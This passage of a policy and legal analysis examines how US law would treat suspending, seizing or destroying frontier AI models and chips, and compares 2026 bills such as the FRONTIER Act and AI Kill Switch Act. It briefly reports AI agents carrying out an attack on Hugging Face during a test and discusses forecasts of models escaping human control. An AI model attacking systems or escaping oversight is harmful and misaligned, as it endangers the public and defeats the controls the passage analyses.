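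A developer whose model was suspended for 90 days would therefore probably receive no compensation, especially if it could still sell its other models, as Anthropic could in June. A company whose only product was suspended indefinitely would have a stronger claim.

The customers would have an even weaker claim. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output during the First World War, and a buyer lost a valuable contract. The Court held that the government had made the contract useless but had not taken it. If a hospital built its records system around a model that was later suspended, it would bear its own loss unless its contract with the developer covered it.

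### Seizing weights or chips

Officials have more reason to seize property without warning if the owner can move or hide it. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht* (1974), the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico seize a yacht without a prior hearing after police found marijuana aboard, because the owner could have sailed it away. In 1993, the Court ruled that the federal government should have held a hearing before seizing a drug offender's house in Hawaii, because the house could not be moved.

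Weights are like the yacht, because a company that learns of a planned seizure can copy them to another country within hours. A data center is more like the house, because its operator could move some chips but probably not a hundred thousand before a judge ruled. Due process would therefore favor a hearing before officials seized the chips, unless the company could not or would not switch them off.

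The payment rule is stricter for seizures than for restrictions. *Horne*, the raisin case, established that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, just as it must for land, no matter how much the owner has left. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, made this argument against Senator Sanders's proposal to take half the stock of major AI companies. It cited Richard Epstein and Eduardo Peñalver, scholars who disagree about most political and legal questions but agree that the government must compensate owners for outright confiscation. By the same logic, seizing half of a company's chips would be a taking.

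Weights complicate the rule because officials can take a copy and leave the original. If they seize a copy and use it only for testing, the question, as in *Monsanto*, is what legal assurances the company had when it supplied that copy. If they take every copy, the company loses the whole asset, and *Horne* would apply far more directly.

The government also owes money if it takes over a business and runs it. In 1943 President Roosevelt seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. Pewee Coal's managers stayed in their jobs but had to run the mine for the government. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court held, five to four, that this was a taking. The sum at stake was only about $2,200, the cost of a pay increase the government had ordered.

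Officials can close a mine and owe nothing, as in *Central Eureka*, but they have to pay if they take control of the mine and keep it running. The same distinction would make it cheaper to order an AI company to stop than to take over its data center, even if the takeover did less harm to the company's customers.

The government cannot make an unauthorized seizure lawful by offering to pay for it. *Pewee Coal* was about compensation, but the steel companies in *Youngstown* argued that the president had no power to seize their mills at all. They won an order returning the mills. One reason the Court did not make them wait for damages was that earlier cases had cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything after an unlawful seizure. A developer facing a seizure that no statute authorized would likewise ask a judge to stop it at once.

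If the developer had committed a crime, Congress could let the government confiscate its property without paying. Forfeiture can also take property from people who did nothing wrong. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), a woman lost her share of a car because her husband had used it with a prostitute, and the Court held that she was not entitled to compensation. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill promises compensation to "innocent parties" in an AI emergency, which could protect investors or cloud companies in her position. A clear definition of "innocent" would matter, because a developer whose model became dangerous despite proper precautions would also claim to be innocent.

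### Destroying them

In 1906 Chicago health officials demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage company, saying the meat had gone bad. A city ordinance, reprinted in the U.S. Reports under *North American Storage Co. v. Chicago*, required anyone storing food to keep it wholesome. The company refused to give up the barrels and sued. It argued that the meat could stay frozen while a court decided whether it was fit to eat.

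The Supreme Court ruled for the city in 1908, holding that officials could destroy spoiled food without a prior hearing, even if a delay might have been safe. LSU Law's *The Classic Case of Destruction of Bad Food without a Hearing* emphasizes that the owner could still sue afterwards, despite the officials' finding that the meat was bad. If the meat turned out to be wholesome, the people who destroyed it could be liable.

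The precedent is weaker support for destroying a model than it first appears. If officials had been mistaken, the company would have lost 47 barrels of replaceable poultry, whereas destroying the only copy of a model's weights would erase months of work. Suing afterwards is also harder than it was in 1908, because federal officials now have broad immunity from personal lawsuits. Under *Mathews*, a judge would ask why the chips or weights could not sit unused until a hearing. Officials would have a good answer only if switching the system off had failed or an enemy was about to capture it.

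The government's most useful case on payment is *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Cedar rust is a fungus that does little harm to red cedars but ruins apples on nearby trees. Virginia, where apples were a major crop, ordered landowners to cut down cedars within two miles of an orchard if the trees carried the fungus or might carry it. The Millers received $100 toward the cost of felling their trees and could keep the wood. The Court held that the state owed them nothing for the lost trees, because it had to choose which kind of property to save and could choose the more valuable one. The law did let owners appeal to a court before the cutting.

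In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay oil companies for terminals that the American army had blown up in Manila to keep the advancing Japanese from using them. The army destroyed the terminals on December 31, 1941, and Japanese troops entered the city two days later. The government had paid for the fuel and transport equipment it used or destroyed. The justices relied partly on the old rule that officials who tear down a house to stop a fire from spreading need not pay its owner.

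### How far does public necessity reach?

Courts still disagree about the limits of this exception, which lawyers call public necessity. In 2020 police in McKinney, Texas, used explosives, tear gas and an armored vehicle to reach an armed fugitive inside Vicki Baker's house, causing more than $50,000 in damage. Baker had done nothing wrong, and a jury ruled for her, but the Fifth Circuit held in 2023 that the Constitution does not require payment when officers must damage property during an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people.

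The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in 2024. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that the Court had never settled whether the government must pay when police destroy an innocent person's property to protect the public. The two justices are on opposite sides of the Court's ideological divide, so an owner might find support from both sides if the Court took up the question.

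A 2013 decision by the Federal Circuit matters more for AI, because that court hears appeals in most claims for payment from the federal government. The Forest Service had burned a timber company's trees to slow a wildfire in California. A trial judge dismissed the company's claim on the ground of necessity, but the Federal Circuit revived it, holding that the necessity exception requires an actual emergency and an imminent danger. The government couldn't win merely by pointing out that it had been fighting a fire.

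Musser, who writes mainly about forcing companies to disclose secrets, suggests that the rules on emergencies and public health might also excuse the government from paying for some AI regulations. He presents this as an argument to try in court, not as settled law. The argument would be much harder to make for an order to destroy a company's chips than for an order to describe its safety tests.

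### Is a predicted danger enough?

A developer could object that the danger from a model is only predicted, whereas the dangers in the cedar rust and Manila cases were known. Botanists knew how cedar rust spread and could see its effect on apples, and the army in Manila knew how close the Japanese were. A forecast that a model will escape human control depends on contested theories and on tests that measure behavior imperfectly. If a forecast alone were enough, officials could destroy nearly any new technology without paying for it.

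Supporters of emergency powers reply that some harms are irreversible, so it may be too late to act by the time there is proof. *Miller* supports them more than objectors acknowledge, because Virginia did not have to show that each cedar was infected or would infect a particular apple tree.

The reply is convincing for a suspension but much less so for destruction. A halted model can't escape while experts study it, and officials can restart it if they were wrong. Destroying the only copy of the weights is irreversible and removes the best evidence of whether the danger was real. The cedars were different because they would have kept spreading the fungus until they were cut down.

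Evidence of something the model has already done would help the government in either case. After the attack on Hugging Face, officials could have shown a judge logs of what the agents did, which are much closer to evidence of infected apples than to a forecast.

### Orders to delete models

The government has already made companies delete AI models, but in cases about personal data rather than the models' power. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app company, which it accused of using some customers' photos to develop face recognition without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the resulting models as well as photos it should not have kept. A year later WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

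The theory behind these orders is that a company should not profit from data it had no right to use. If it could keep the model, it would lose very little by deleting the data. A frontier developer that trained its model lawfully has no wrongful gain to give up, so the theory would not justify destroying its model because of what the model might do.

The commission's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid comes somewhat closer. The pharmacy chain's face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and Rite Aid had to delete its images and any algorithms it had developed from them. The complaint was mainly about what the system did to people, but that harm had already happened.

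All three companies agreed to their orders, so no judge had to decide whether the commission could have imposed deletion over their objections or whether the Fifth Amendment required payment. A settlement binds only the company that signs it. The models were also much smaller than a frontier system, and a company is more likely to accept the loss of a model it can afford to replace. The settlements show that deletion is a workable remedy, but they are weak precedent for destroying lawful property.

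### What would 100,000 chips cost?

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 AI chips that cost $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total, and expects them to last four years. If their value falls evenly, they lose about $2.05 million a day. A 90-day halt would idle about $185 million worth of computing, or 6 percent of the purchase price. Destroying the chips would cost $3 billion if they were new and $2.25 billion if they were a year old.

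| | 90-day halt | Destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in hardware value | About $185 million | $3 billion new, $2.25 billion after a year |
| May officials act before a hearing? | Probably, with evidence of an imminent danger | Only if switching the chips off would not remove the danger |
| Must the government pay? | Probably not | Probably, unless an actual emergency made it necessary |

A court would treat the halt much like the building ban at Lake Tahoe. The company keeps its chips, the chips keep most of their value, and the halt lasts only 90 days, whereas judges become suspicious of bans that last more than a year. The loss might be larger than $185 million, because new chips lose value fastest and the company would also lose sales. The loss would be much smaller if the order covered one model and the chips could run others.

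Destroying hardware leaves its owner with scrap. The government would cite *Miller* and argue that it had removed a public danger and gained nothing for itself. The developer would answer that the state let the Millers keep the wood, and that nobody could make a cedar harmless without cutting it down, whereas cutting the power makes a chip harmless. The developer has the better argument unless officials faced an emergency like the Japanese advance on Manila.

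The figures also help test the claim that irreversible harm justifies acting early. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a $185 million halt is worth its price if it removes a risk of at least about one in 5,400. Destroying $3 billion worth of chips would be worth it only if it removed a risk of at least about one in 333. But if the halt has already removed nearly all the danger, destroying the chips must be worth it for the small risk that remains.

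A duty to pay would rarely stop the government from acting. Owners can usually sue the United States for compensation afterwards, so judges seldom block a federal action merely because it takes property. The chips would be easy to value because they have a market price. Model weights are seldom sold, and their value could be anything from the cost of training them to most of the company's worth. Musser recommends that AI laws send such disputes to arbitration first, a method the Supreme Court accepted in *Monsanto*. He adds that courts are less likely to strike down an entire law if it has its own procedure for compensation.

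Free-market critics have a good reason to want the government to have a duty to pay even where the Constitution does not impose one, because officials who can destroy $3 billion worth of equipment without paying for it may do so too readily. But a promise to pay in every case would make taxpayers insure developers against the consequences of building something dangerous. Congress could pay in full when a later hearing finds that the danger was not real, and pay nothing when the developer had broken a safety rule.

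### Sealing chips instead

One reader of Mowshowitz's post imagined the government firing missiles into Google's data centers and arguing about the law afterwards. Officials could nearly always take a gentler option, such as cutting the power, disconnecting the network cables and putting tamper-evident seals on the equipment. International inspectors already use such seals on nuclear material and equipment. The developer could also encrypt the only remaining copy of a model's weights and leave the key with a court.

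Sealing the site would serve the government almost as well as destruction in most emergencies. It works quickly, and officials can reverse it if they turn out to be wrong. It would fail if a hostile army was about to capture the site, or if the people guarding it were helping the model's operators. Once a model's weights were on thousands of private computers, neither sealing the site nor destroying the developer's copy would help.

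Whether the government has to pay depends partly on how it seals the chips, and for how long. If the chips stay in the company's building under a temporary order not to use them, the case resembles that of the closed gold mines. If officials move them to a federal warehouse, that looks like a seizure under *Horne*. A four-year seal would make the chips nearly worthless, and a court might then treat it as destruction.

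Congress could reduce both the company's loss and the risk of a claim by letting the company sell or lease sealed chips for harmless uses, such as weather forecasting. New York had let the owners of Grand Central transfer their unused building rights to nearby sites, and the Supreme Court counted that against their claim for compensation.

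## How have newer proposals been drafted to meet the objections?

Most of these objections were to bills from 2024 and 2025 that would have let officials withhold a permit, block a release or demand a model's weights. Critics of licensing have proposed alternatives, and some of their ideas appear in the 2026 bills.

### Private certifiers

In a 2025 paper on the private governance of frontier AI, Dean Ball proposed that the government authorize private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met a certifier's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Officials would supervise the certifiers and could revoke a careless certifier's authority, but they would not rule on individual models.

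This design removes the decision that free-market critics fear most, an official's ruling on whether a model can be released, so officials could not hold a model back to punish its maker. Certifiers could also update their standards as quickly as the technology changed, without months of public comment.

The main weakness is that the developer chooses its certifier. Before 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. A reckless developer could also stay out of the system and risk being sued. People harmed by a certified model would lose a claim against the company that was best placed to prevent the misuse.

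Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation traces the idea to "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023. The government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to meet them. King expects competition to reward good work, since developers will avoid slow or incompetent auditors and the government can take away a bad auditor's license. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, instead expects auditors under Illinois's new audit law to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Both incentives are real, and the government would have to catch weak audits early, because a weak audit looks much like a thorough one until something goes wrong.

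### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan wrote the Carnegie Endowment's proposal to regulate the company as a whole. The rules would apply to companies that spend enough on AI research and development. They would govern, among other things, how these companies protect model weights and how their staff use unreleased models.

This approach suits dangers that arise inside a laboratory, such as theft or a model that escapes a test. It also does not require separate approval for each model, so a slow agency would not delay releases.

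But spending, like computing power, is only a proxy for danger. A small laboratory that found a much cheaper training method could build a dangerous model and stay exempt, while a rich company might spend billions on harmless products. A company could also divide its spending among subsidiaries, although Congress can prevent that by counting their spending together.

### Lawsuits and insurance

Many free-market critics would rather let people sue after a model causes harm than have officials inspect it beforehand. Under the ordinary negligence rule, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove that the model caused the harm. Both rules give developers a reason to be careful without telling them how or requiring a permit or inspection.

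Congress could also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer's own money is at stake, so it has reason to inspect the developer and charge more for bad practices. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, worked this way, and its engineers inspected the boilers it insured. If a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, a fair premium is at least $10 million, and halving the risk saves $5 million a year.

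Nobody has figures for the odds of an AI catastrophe like those insurers had for boiler explosions, which happened often enough for them to learn the odds. One flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once. Nuclear power had a similar problem, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover a major accident. Reactor owners now buy about $500 million of insurance for each site and share the cost of a larger accident, up to roughly $16 billion in total. Congress would have to decide who pays for damage above that limit.

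A developer also can't pay more in damages than the company is worth, which is too little to deter the worst disasters. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages when a model does modest harm but comes close to doing far more. The developer would then pay for some of the risk it took while it still had the money.

The Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages would restrict awards for the risk of a disaster that did not happen. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that punitive awards of more than nine times the actual damages will rarely be constitutional. Suppose an incident caused $10 million in damage and carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster was $1 billion, but a court could usually award no more than about $90 million in punitive damages. A jury would also have to estimate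 how likely the disaster had been.

Liability therefore complements safety rules well but is a poor replacement for them where the danger is catastrophic. The main federal drafts of 2026 leave room for liability by preserving state laws that apply to everyone, including those that allow ordinary injury suits.

### From a 300-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. The nearly 300-page draft covered schools and the job market as well as frontier models. It would have required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and licensed private auditors would have judged whether the plans were good enough. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would have overseen the auditors with $100 million a year. In return, the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating" the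 development of AI models for three years.

The Cato Institute was fairly friendly to the draft. It thought a clear process would be better for innovation than the improvised export controls on Anthropic, and that private auditors might stop officials from "crying wolf" about a company they disliked. It worried that licensing the auditors could lead to regulatory capture. It also disliked that most of the new system would expire after three years, because any progress could be lost if Congress did not renew it.

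Bullock, a safety advocate at the Institute for Law & AI, called the proposal the best federal framework anyone had put forward but thought Congress should not pass it as written. He objected mainly to the loss of state laws. He also pointed out that a developer could hire an auditor, open its own records to them and then ignore their advice.

Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced a much shorter bill in the U.S. House, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It keeps the auditors, adds emergency orders and narrows the bar on state laws. King reports that Bullock then called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

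The FRONTIER Act combines a compute threshold with company size. All three of its tiers apply only to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety plan; hire a yearly compliance auditor; register |
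| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed auditor to judge whether safeguards are adequate |

These tiers address much of the complaint about small companies. If a compliance audit costs $1 million a year, three years of audits would come to 0.3 percent of the smallest AI budget that would make a company "large". The thresholds for the very large tier are also high. Epoch AI's estimates put Anthropic's 2025 revenue and spending both just below them, though the bill uses three-year totals.

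Registration resembles licensing in that a large developer may not train or run a frontier model without a current filing. But the filing only lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject it for safety reasons. The penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day, a small sum for a company of this size.

### What the auditors can do

A very large developer must let its licensed auditor see unredacted records and systems and talk to its staff. The auditor reports to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to explain how it will address any problems, and the auditor has another week to say whether that is enough. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

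Because the auditor cannot block a release, the bill avoids most of the constitutional problems with giving public power to private bodies, but it also leaves much of Bullock's earlier complaint unaddressed. The bill sets a fine of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an auditor or respond to its report, but the listed violations don't clearly include rejecting the auditor's advice. The department must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and the system's strength depends largely on those rules.

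The bill borrows Ball's licensed private bodies but makes them compulsory for the largest companies. It also shifts the protection against lawsuits to the auditors, who are immune from claims over a catastrophe unless they caused death or serious injury through willful misconduct. Few firms might take the job without some protection, but this much makes losing the license the main penalty for a careless audit. The department must revoke an auditor's license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had warned of the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored.

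Auditors must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Free-market critics should prefer this test to one that ignores benefits. But it is very hard to apply, because an optimistic forecast of medical discoveries could justify almost any risk, and two competent auditors might reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

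The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model in two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must first either give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem or explain in writing why there is no time. A final order requires a written finding based on stated facts and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly but must make a new finding each time.

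If the Secretary issues a provisional order on March 1 and the developer asks for a hearing on March 3, the Secretary must decide by April 2. A provisional order can last 45 days, but after a hearing it lapses within a week of the decision, so this one would end by April 9 unless the Secretary had issued a final order. A final order issued on April 9 would last until July 8.

At the hearing, the Secretary must share all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. Anthropic had neither protection in June. But the bill does not say how much evidence is adequate, and someone the Secretary chose may run the hearing.

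The developer generally can't go to court until the order is final, which in this example means waiting 39 days. The bill exempts claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. A company that accepts the law but believes the Secretary is punishing it for criticism may not fit that exception, although judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring a constitutional claim. The controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, so a provisional order could do the same damage and end before any judge reviewed it. The strip-mining law that the Supreme Court upheld in 1981 required a response to requests for temporary relief within five days, and Congress could add a similar deadline here.

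After a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn the order if it is unlawful or arbitrary, but not merely because another official might have decided differently.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Read literally, this covers a present risk of harm that is years away, so a Secretary could use it against a model that had done nothing alarming. Requiring evidence that the harm was likely to happen soon would fit the bill's purpose better and make an order easier to defend in court.

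Defying an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years. The government would have to sue to collect the fine, so the bill largely avoids the problem of agencies imposing penalties without a jury. The bill doesn't authorize the government to seize weights or destroy chips, and it doesn't promise compensation for a mistaken suspension.

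### The exclusivity clause

Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might apply to an informal request like the one OpenAI received in June.

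This clause is the bill's best answer to the fear that a new statute would merely add to the president's existing powers, but it depends on the government's reason for acting. Howard Lutnick justified the June controls by pointing to foreign military intelligence, and a later Secretary could say that spying is a different problem from catastrophic risk. Congress could fix this by also listing the older statutes that officials may not use to control access to a frontier model, with a narrow exception for genuine exports.

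### Homeland Security or a judge

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. They would therefore have a working switch before an emergency, which the FRONTIER Act does not expressly require.

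The bill's coverage is oddly narrow. It applies to a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A newly released model has no earnings from the previous year, so the most capable system on the market might be exempt for months unless the law treated it as a version of an older one. The bill also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began in such a test with an unreleased model.

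Anthropic's draft of October 2026 would let only a federal judge suspend a model. It does more than either House bill to keep the decision away from officials who answer to the president, and it would protect Anthropic from a repeat of what happened to it in June. Courts can issue temporary orders within hours, but a judge hearing an urgent request would have to rely heavily on the government's experts and might refuse to act on uncertain evidence. Congress could combine the two designs by letting the Secretary suspend a model for three days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

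The table compares the House bills with the Romney bill and with what the government did in June.

| Power | Who can stop a model | On what showing | For how long | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | No fixed limit; lasted 18 days | Very limited |
| Romney bill (2024) | Review office in the Commerce Department | National security risk not sufficiently mitigated | Until the office or the Secretary reverses it | Second review or appeal to the Secretary |
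| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days | Hearing in the department; almost no court review |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Secretary of Commerce | Written finding of that risk | 90 days, renewable | Federal court in Washington |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | System capable of catastrophic harm | No limit reported | Probably an ordinary lawsuit |

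None of these orders would do much about an open-weight model once people had downloaded it. A FRONTIER Act order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly works with them, but not a stranger running a copy.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The 2024 model bill told its agency to tighten inadequate thresholds but not to relax needlessly strict ones. The FRONTIER Act does the reverse by requiring the department to review the thresholds at least every two years and allowing it only to raise them. The department therefore cannot extend regulation to smaller companies on its own, which prevents the gradual growth in regulation that free-market critics predict.

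It also leaves the agency unable to respond if dangerous models can be trained with less compute. King, who supports the bill, wants the department to be able to raise or lower the compute threshold, or to cover any model that scores high enough on tests of dangerous abilities. His proposal would track danger better, but the department would choose the tests, which would restore some of the discretion the drafters had removed. Congress could let the department lower the threshold temporarily, until Congress votes on the change, if the department first publishes evidence that models below the threshold are dangerous.

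King also objects that a company must pass both the revenue and spending tests to count as very large. A laboratory that spent well over $10 billion before selling anything would not qualify. The gap is wider than he suggests, because such a laboratory would not reach the middle tier either. It would have to report incidents and publish a report if it released a model, but it would not need a safety plan or an auditor. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it, but would have much less information about what it was doing.

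The bill creates a confidential channel that any member of the public can use to report a serious incident, so Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* is not quite right to criticize it for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on a forum popular with safety researchers, is more exact in saying that an employee can send in a report but has no protection from being fired for it. The sponsors dropped the earlier draft's whistleblower section. Bullock had thought that section too weak, because it protected only people who reported a violation of law, and a laboratory can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. Restoring it in a stronger form would cost careful companies almost nothing.

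### When developers draft their own rules

OpenAI published a blueprint in June, and Anthropic published its draft in October. Both companies know a great deal about frontier models and would be subject to the rules they propose. A company may suggest duties that it already meets and its rivals do not, or leave out duties it would find expensive.

The same worry applies to drafts that members of Congress write. According to Bullock, the June draft copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's SB 53, which resembled what the leading developers already did. He says xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare, general safety plan. A rule based on existing practice can make careless companies catch up, but only if an official or auditor can reject an empty plan.

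A proposal can be sound even if it serves the company that wrote it. Anthropic's rule about judges would protect its competitors as much as itself, and people who distrust the company can support the rule because they distrust the president. A better test is how much a proposal would burden the company that wrote it. A developer that asks for audits of unreleased models, or for penalties that would have applied to its own past incidents, deserves more trust than one that asks mainly for limits on the government and an end to state laws.

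### Why opponents of regulation support a federal law

Preemption means federal law displaces state law. Many people who oppose federal rules on AI support preemption, which seems inconsistent, especially for those who usually want the federal government to leave more to the states.

Their first reason is cost. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, in a November 2025 analysis, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced that year and 131 enacted. Few of these concern frontier models, but a developer that sells in every state has to check them all. Matt Schruers, who runs the association, cites state online safety laws that require companies to verify a user's age while restricting the personal information needed to do so.

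The second reason for preemption is that one state can end up regulating the whole country. A company rarely trains a separate model for California, so California's rules affect users in Texas, who cannot vote in California. The Cato Institute doubts that even a state law limited to the use of AI would affect only that state in practice. This is the strongest argument for preemption, and people who favor local government can accept it.

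Preemption can also be used to reduce regulation at every level. Bullock notes that Obernolte supported a 2025 proposal to freeze state AI laws and replace them with essentially nothing. The Senate removed that ten-year freeze from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Someone who supported the freeze but opposes the FRONTIER Act wants fewer rules at both the state and federal levels.

The administration then tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws, according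 to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Critics who think officials need clear authority from Congress to regulate AI should also require it when officials try to remove a state's rules.

Some Republicans oppose preemption, including Doug Fiefia, a Utah state lawmaker who wrote a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate. Fiefia later joined 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states in opposing the Great American AI Act's three-year freeze. He told a Washington panel on December 1 that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

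The FRONTIER Act displaces fewer state laws than the draft would have. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, and this bar has no expiry date. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce ordinary laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets, although a court might question whether an obligation that already exists is "new". In return, state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

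The bar on state rules also covers more developers than the federal duties do. The duties apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but the bar protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. If a company used 10^25 operations to train a model for designing viruses, federal law would not require it to report a dangerous incident, and no state could require it to. Uniform rules do not depend on this gap, and Congress could close it by limiting the bar to developers that the federal law regulates.

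Trahan's reworked bill, which she summarized on November 19, would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. That would not provide the single standard for all 50 states that Schruers wants. A company would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, and courts would have to decide which of two different audit rules protects people more. A compromise might let federal rules replace state ones on the format and timing of reports while letting states demand stronger safeguards.

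### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Because the accord has no legal force, it raises few of the constitutional problems that a statute would, and each company can largely decide how much to spend on it.

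But the accord does not settle who can stop a dangerous model. A company can leave when its promises become expensive to keep, and a new laboratory may never sign. The accord does not limit the government either. Officials could still use export controls against a signatory, and after what happened in June, a company may not feel free to refuse a request. For critics who worry mainly about official discretion, a voluntary accord that leaves older powers unrestricted may be worse than the FRONTIER Act, which would at least require written reasons and a hearing.

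### The last weeks of the old Congress

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In November, Obernolte said House Republicans hoped to pass their summer AI bill before Democrats take over on January 3, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The newspaper reports that the bill would give CAISI $100 million a year, a provision in the Great American AI Act draft but not in the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

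Democrats will control both chambers in January, so they have little reason to accept a Republican version in December. Lieu still wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before January. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on November 18. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would leave stricter state laws in place. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, will help lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues say already has more than two dozen members from both parties. In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have a separate draft.

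Keith reports that neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and that Schruers expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be. The states may act sooner, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and Fiefia, now a state senator-elect, plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah.
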